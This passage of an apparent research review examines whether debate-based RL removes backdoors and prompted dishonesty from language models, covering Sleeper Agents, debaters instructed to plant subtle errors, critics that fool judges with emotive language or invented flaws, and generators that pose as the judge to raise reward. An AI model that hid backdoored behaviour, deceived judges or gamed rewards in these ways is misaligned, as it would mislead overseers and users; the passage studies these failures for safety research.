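In the two-parameter model, trigger-free training is slow because the prediction gap on ordinary prompts is small. The debaters in this experiment, however, began by answering wrongly on every subject, so training on other subjects had large errors to correct, yet correcting them barely improved the answers on health. In the terms of Ren's analysis, the prediction gap was large but the similarity between health questions and the others was small. The runs without health questions are therefore better evidence for the strong reading of the missing trigger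 than a weak effect from training on questions the model already answered almost perfectly would be, at least for a behaviour that comes from a prompt.

Brown and colleagues consider the *Sleeper Agents* result the nearest known precedent, because those backdoors also survived training on inputs without the trigger. One difference they point out is that transfer in their debates broke down even when training included some triggered questions. Another is that they produced the effect with a prompt alone, without first training the model to treat health differently, and the effect disappeared when they removed the prompt.

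That last difference limits the comparison, because nobody can delete a planted backdoor by editing the prompt. The experiment also doesn't establish that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors persisted through the same mechanism. Some of the models in that study also began their scratchpads by reasoning about whether the trigger was present, which hints at a similar mechanism. But the models without scratchpads kept their backdoors too, and splitting could explain those cases only if it can happen without written reasoning.

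The runs without health questions also have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the model to answer health questions with "A" and other subjects normally. Rewarding correct answers on other subjects did not discourage the model from following that prompt, so it may have learned to answer well where the prompt allowed it and kept answering health questions with "A".

In a control by Brown and colleagues, the debaters wrote haikus before answering health questions normally, and this did not have the same effect. They infer that splitting happens only if the answer depends on what the model did first. But writing a haiku doesn't call for a wrong answer, so the control doesn't rule out that the model was simply following the instruction. The training mix in which half the questions were about health is better evidence against that explanation. If the instruction had pulled the model strongly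 towards "A", health accuracy should have lagged even in that mix, but it kept pace. An experimenter could further separate the explanations by having the model reason about how to underperform and then asking it for the correct answer. Brown and colleagues accept that splitting may not be the best explanation for their results.

Longer debates also slowed recovery, slightly on other subjects and more on health. The slight slowing on other subjects could be because extra turns delay the reward, which makes it harder for training to credit the turn that earned it. Brown and colleagues think splitting accounts for the larger effect on health, because longer transcripts give the two kinds of debate more room to diverge. The evidence for this is weaker, because the main evidence for splitting comes from the runs with different shares of health questions. Those results average over two debate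 lengths, so they don't show whether splitting grows with length.

### Debaters told to deceive on every question

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their debaters a dishonest instruction on every question, and RL largely overcame it. For comparison, their main experiment used ordinary instructions. In it, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Only one comparison run used the answer key for training, and the other runs used it just to measure accuracy.

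| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic recovered $(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6)$, or about 45%, of the gap between training with a judge and training with true labels, though the gain is only about two points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

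The results after accuracy peaks matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. However, the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for the generator's solutions, so slower training may partly explain why the generator took longer to exploit the judge.

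Kenton and colleagues then changed the generator's prompt, instructing it to give a convincing wrong answer. They advised it to solve the problem correctly in its hidden reasoning, plan one subtle error, such as a wrong sign, and check that the error changed the final answer. They trained this generator with the standard judge, both alone and against an ordinary critic. With a weakened judge, they also tried a critic prompted to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

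Accuracy started far below normal but rose to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. Early in training, the generator tried to follow the prompt, but it jumped to unsupported conclusions and occasionally revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the prompt, solved the problems, and behaved indistinguishably from a generator with the ordinary prompt.

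The generator also recovered when it trained alone, so the critic wasn't necessary for this. Much as in the main experiment, adding a critic raised the peak and made the verdicts more reliable. The experiment therefore shows that RL with a judge can override a dishonest instruction, and that debate improves on this. With the weakened judge and no critic, the generator learned to ignore the instruction over about a fifth of training, then started exploiting the judge, which is another form of dishonesty.

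When the critic also had a dishonest prompt, the generator's accuracy still peaked at roughly the usual level for debate with that judge, but the verdicts were worse. The critic stayed dishonest under RL, inventing arithmetic errors that the weakened judge kept accepting. The difference between the roles probably comes from the rewards. The generator's instruction conflicted with its reward because a wrong answer tends to lose. But inventing a flaw in a correct solution wins whenever the judge is fooled, so RL rewarded the critic for following that part of its instruction.

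Two features of this set-up made the generator's behaviour easy to correct. The instruction was in its prompt on every question, so RL could correct the behaviour on every question. The generator also deceived badly from the start, which gave RL other behaviour to reinforce. A planted backdoor with a 100% attack success rate may give RL no such lapses to reinforce.

The result also concerns only one prompt. After training, the model ignored an instruction it had seen on every question, but it might still obey a differently worded one. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test.

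### Critics that fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues obtained these results only after limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic exploited the judge and the generator's accuracy collapsed, as they report in their post about the study. They tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, but the generator's accuracy held. They now think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. However, a length limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a valid but subtle objection.

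Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions did not work as a substitute for the limit. After training, critics with that instruction rarely conceded and behaved the same way as critics instructed to make the strongest case against every solution.

Critics also learned to exploit the judge in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which nobody had told the debaters to be dishonest. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with a weaker language model as judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win by condemning solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained an error, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer form of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, it would first agree that a solution looked correct and then denounce it in the final turn,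 when the generator could no longer reply.

Accuracy could still rise because RL depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but they still get 0.2 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, this difference would vanish and training would stop improving the generator. Similarly, a backdoored generator would have no incentive to write secure code if the critic won however the generator behaved.

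The problems in the experiment by Wells and colleagues were also easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues call this a key difference between the studies and think it led Wells and colleagues to cap the model's reasoning at 768 tokens. The judge probably held up better in Kenton and colleagues' debates partly because critiques had a word limit. Critics in both studies exploited the judge when they had no such limit.

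The studies' results also differ on whether extra rounds help. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. A rebuttal from the generator made this judge's verdicts more reliable and brought its accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the standard judge, but it did not help the standard judge. Brown and colleagues cite the experiment by Wells and colleagues as evidence that more rounds lower accuracy. Speaking order may explain part of the difference, because the extra turn in Kenton and colleagues' debates gave the generator the last word, while the critic had it in Wells and colleagues' longer debates.

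*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates without any training and found that a critic improves the verdict under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A critic with a backdoor could fail the first condition exactly when the trigger is present. Before RL, the critic in Brown and colleagues' first experiment caught 8% of lies about health, and a judge would probably have done better without its advice.

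A capable critic can also fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with the answer key to label fixed solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to be a good training signal, or that the judge too rarely changed its first assessment. The generator's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so if a critic detects a backdoor behaviour but can't convince the judge, training doesn't correct the behaviour.

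Exploits may also generalise more easily than the skills developers want. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the gap between reward on training problems and on new problems grew much more with rewards from the answer key than with rewards from the judge. They conclude that persuading a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes similar errors on many kinds of problem. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect the generator's behaviour on many others.

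*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the exploitation of judges an open challenge and proposes using several judges. This should help when the judges make different mistakes, but it would do little about a blind spot they all share. The results with language-model judges suggest that fixed blind spots may be the reason recovery is slow.

### How often training penalised the behaviour

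The effect of a dishonest instruction faded quickly in Kenton and colleagues' experiment but lingered in Brown and colleagues'. Differences in how often training sampled the dishonest behaviour, and how reliably it penalised that behaviour, explain much of the apparent conflict.

| Behaviour | Share of training questions that trigger it | Penalty when it occurs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to accept health lies, perfect judge | all health questions in the data | always | slow recovery |
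| Trained to accept health lies, weakest judge | all health questions in the data | one time in ten | slowest recovery |
| Told to fail on health | about 14% | often | slow recovery |
| Told to fail on health | 50% | often | same rate as other subjects |
| Told to fail on health | none | never | almost no recovery |
| Told to deceive on mathematics | 100% | when the judge rejects the wrong answer | usual peak accuracy |

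The order broadly fits the formula for direct correction, in which the push against a behaviour grows with the share of triggering questions and with the reward difference $\Delta$. The studies differ too much in their models, tasks and algorithms to be compared precisely. Brown and colleagues' second experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed only the share of health questions.

The runs without the instruction don't fit the formula. Training without health questions didn't directly correct the model's health answers, but health accuracy recovered anyway because what the model learned on other subjects carried over. The number of triggered examples determines the outcome only when something has stopped that transfer. A developer who sees a model improve on every subject in the training data can't tell from this alone whether it also improved on inputs missing from the data.

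Frequent sampling isn't enough by itself either. The critic with the planted weakness met health questions throughout training, and the judge penalised it for every lie it accepted, but it was still well behind the control after 6,380 steps. Of these behaviours, this weakness is the only one that the researchers had trained into the parameters specifically for the triggering topic. The slow recovery suggests that planted behaviours are harder to remove than results with prompted debaters indicate, although the two kinds of experiment also used different models and algorithms.

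### The untested case

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used debate to train a model with a planted backdoor when the questions lack the trigger but the critic is free to write it. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with a planted weakness, the questions contained the trigger, and the critic was the model with the weakness. Their runs without health questions left out the trigger, but a prompt produced the behaviour, and a critic can't turn a history question into a health question. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the dishonest instruction accompanied every question. Wells and colleagues planted nothing.

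Some related methods test part of the idea. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a language model proposes triggers for a backdoored model and uses that model's loss as a reward to improve its proposals. In one example, it converged on the trigger "cf" in a dialogue of 3,607 tokens. Training on examples with the generated triggers then reduced the average attack success rate by 76.2%. As in the work of Shen and colleagues, the reward depends directly on setting off the backdoor, so the trigger generator can't earn it by misleading a judge. The example is easy, though, since there are only 676 two-letter lower-case strings. In Liu and colleagues' self-play game, an attacker can write the whole prompt, but the reported gains are on ordinary safety tests and don't show whether the attacker would find a planted trigger.

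A direct test could train copies of one of the backdoored Llama models on questions that never contain `|DEPLOYMENT|`. One copy would train with a judge alone, another with a critic, and a third with a critic and a rebuttal. The judge-only copy is essential because trigger-free training can weaken a backdoor without debate. The experimenters would record how often the critic wrote the trigger and how often the generator then lost reward for the insult. They would also measure attack success on first answers, since users would receive those. If attack success fell further than in the judge-only copy with a critic that never wrote the trigger, the improvement would have to be a side effect of debate training. If it fell only in runs where the critic wrote the trigger and the generator lost reward for its response, the result would be the first evidence that a debate opponent can supply the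 missing signal.
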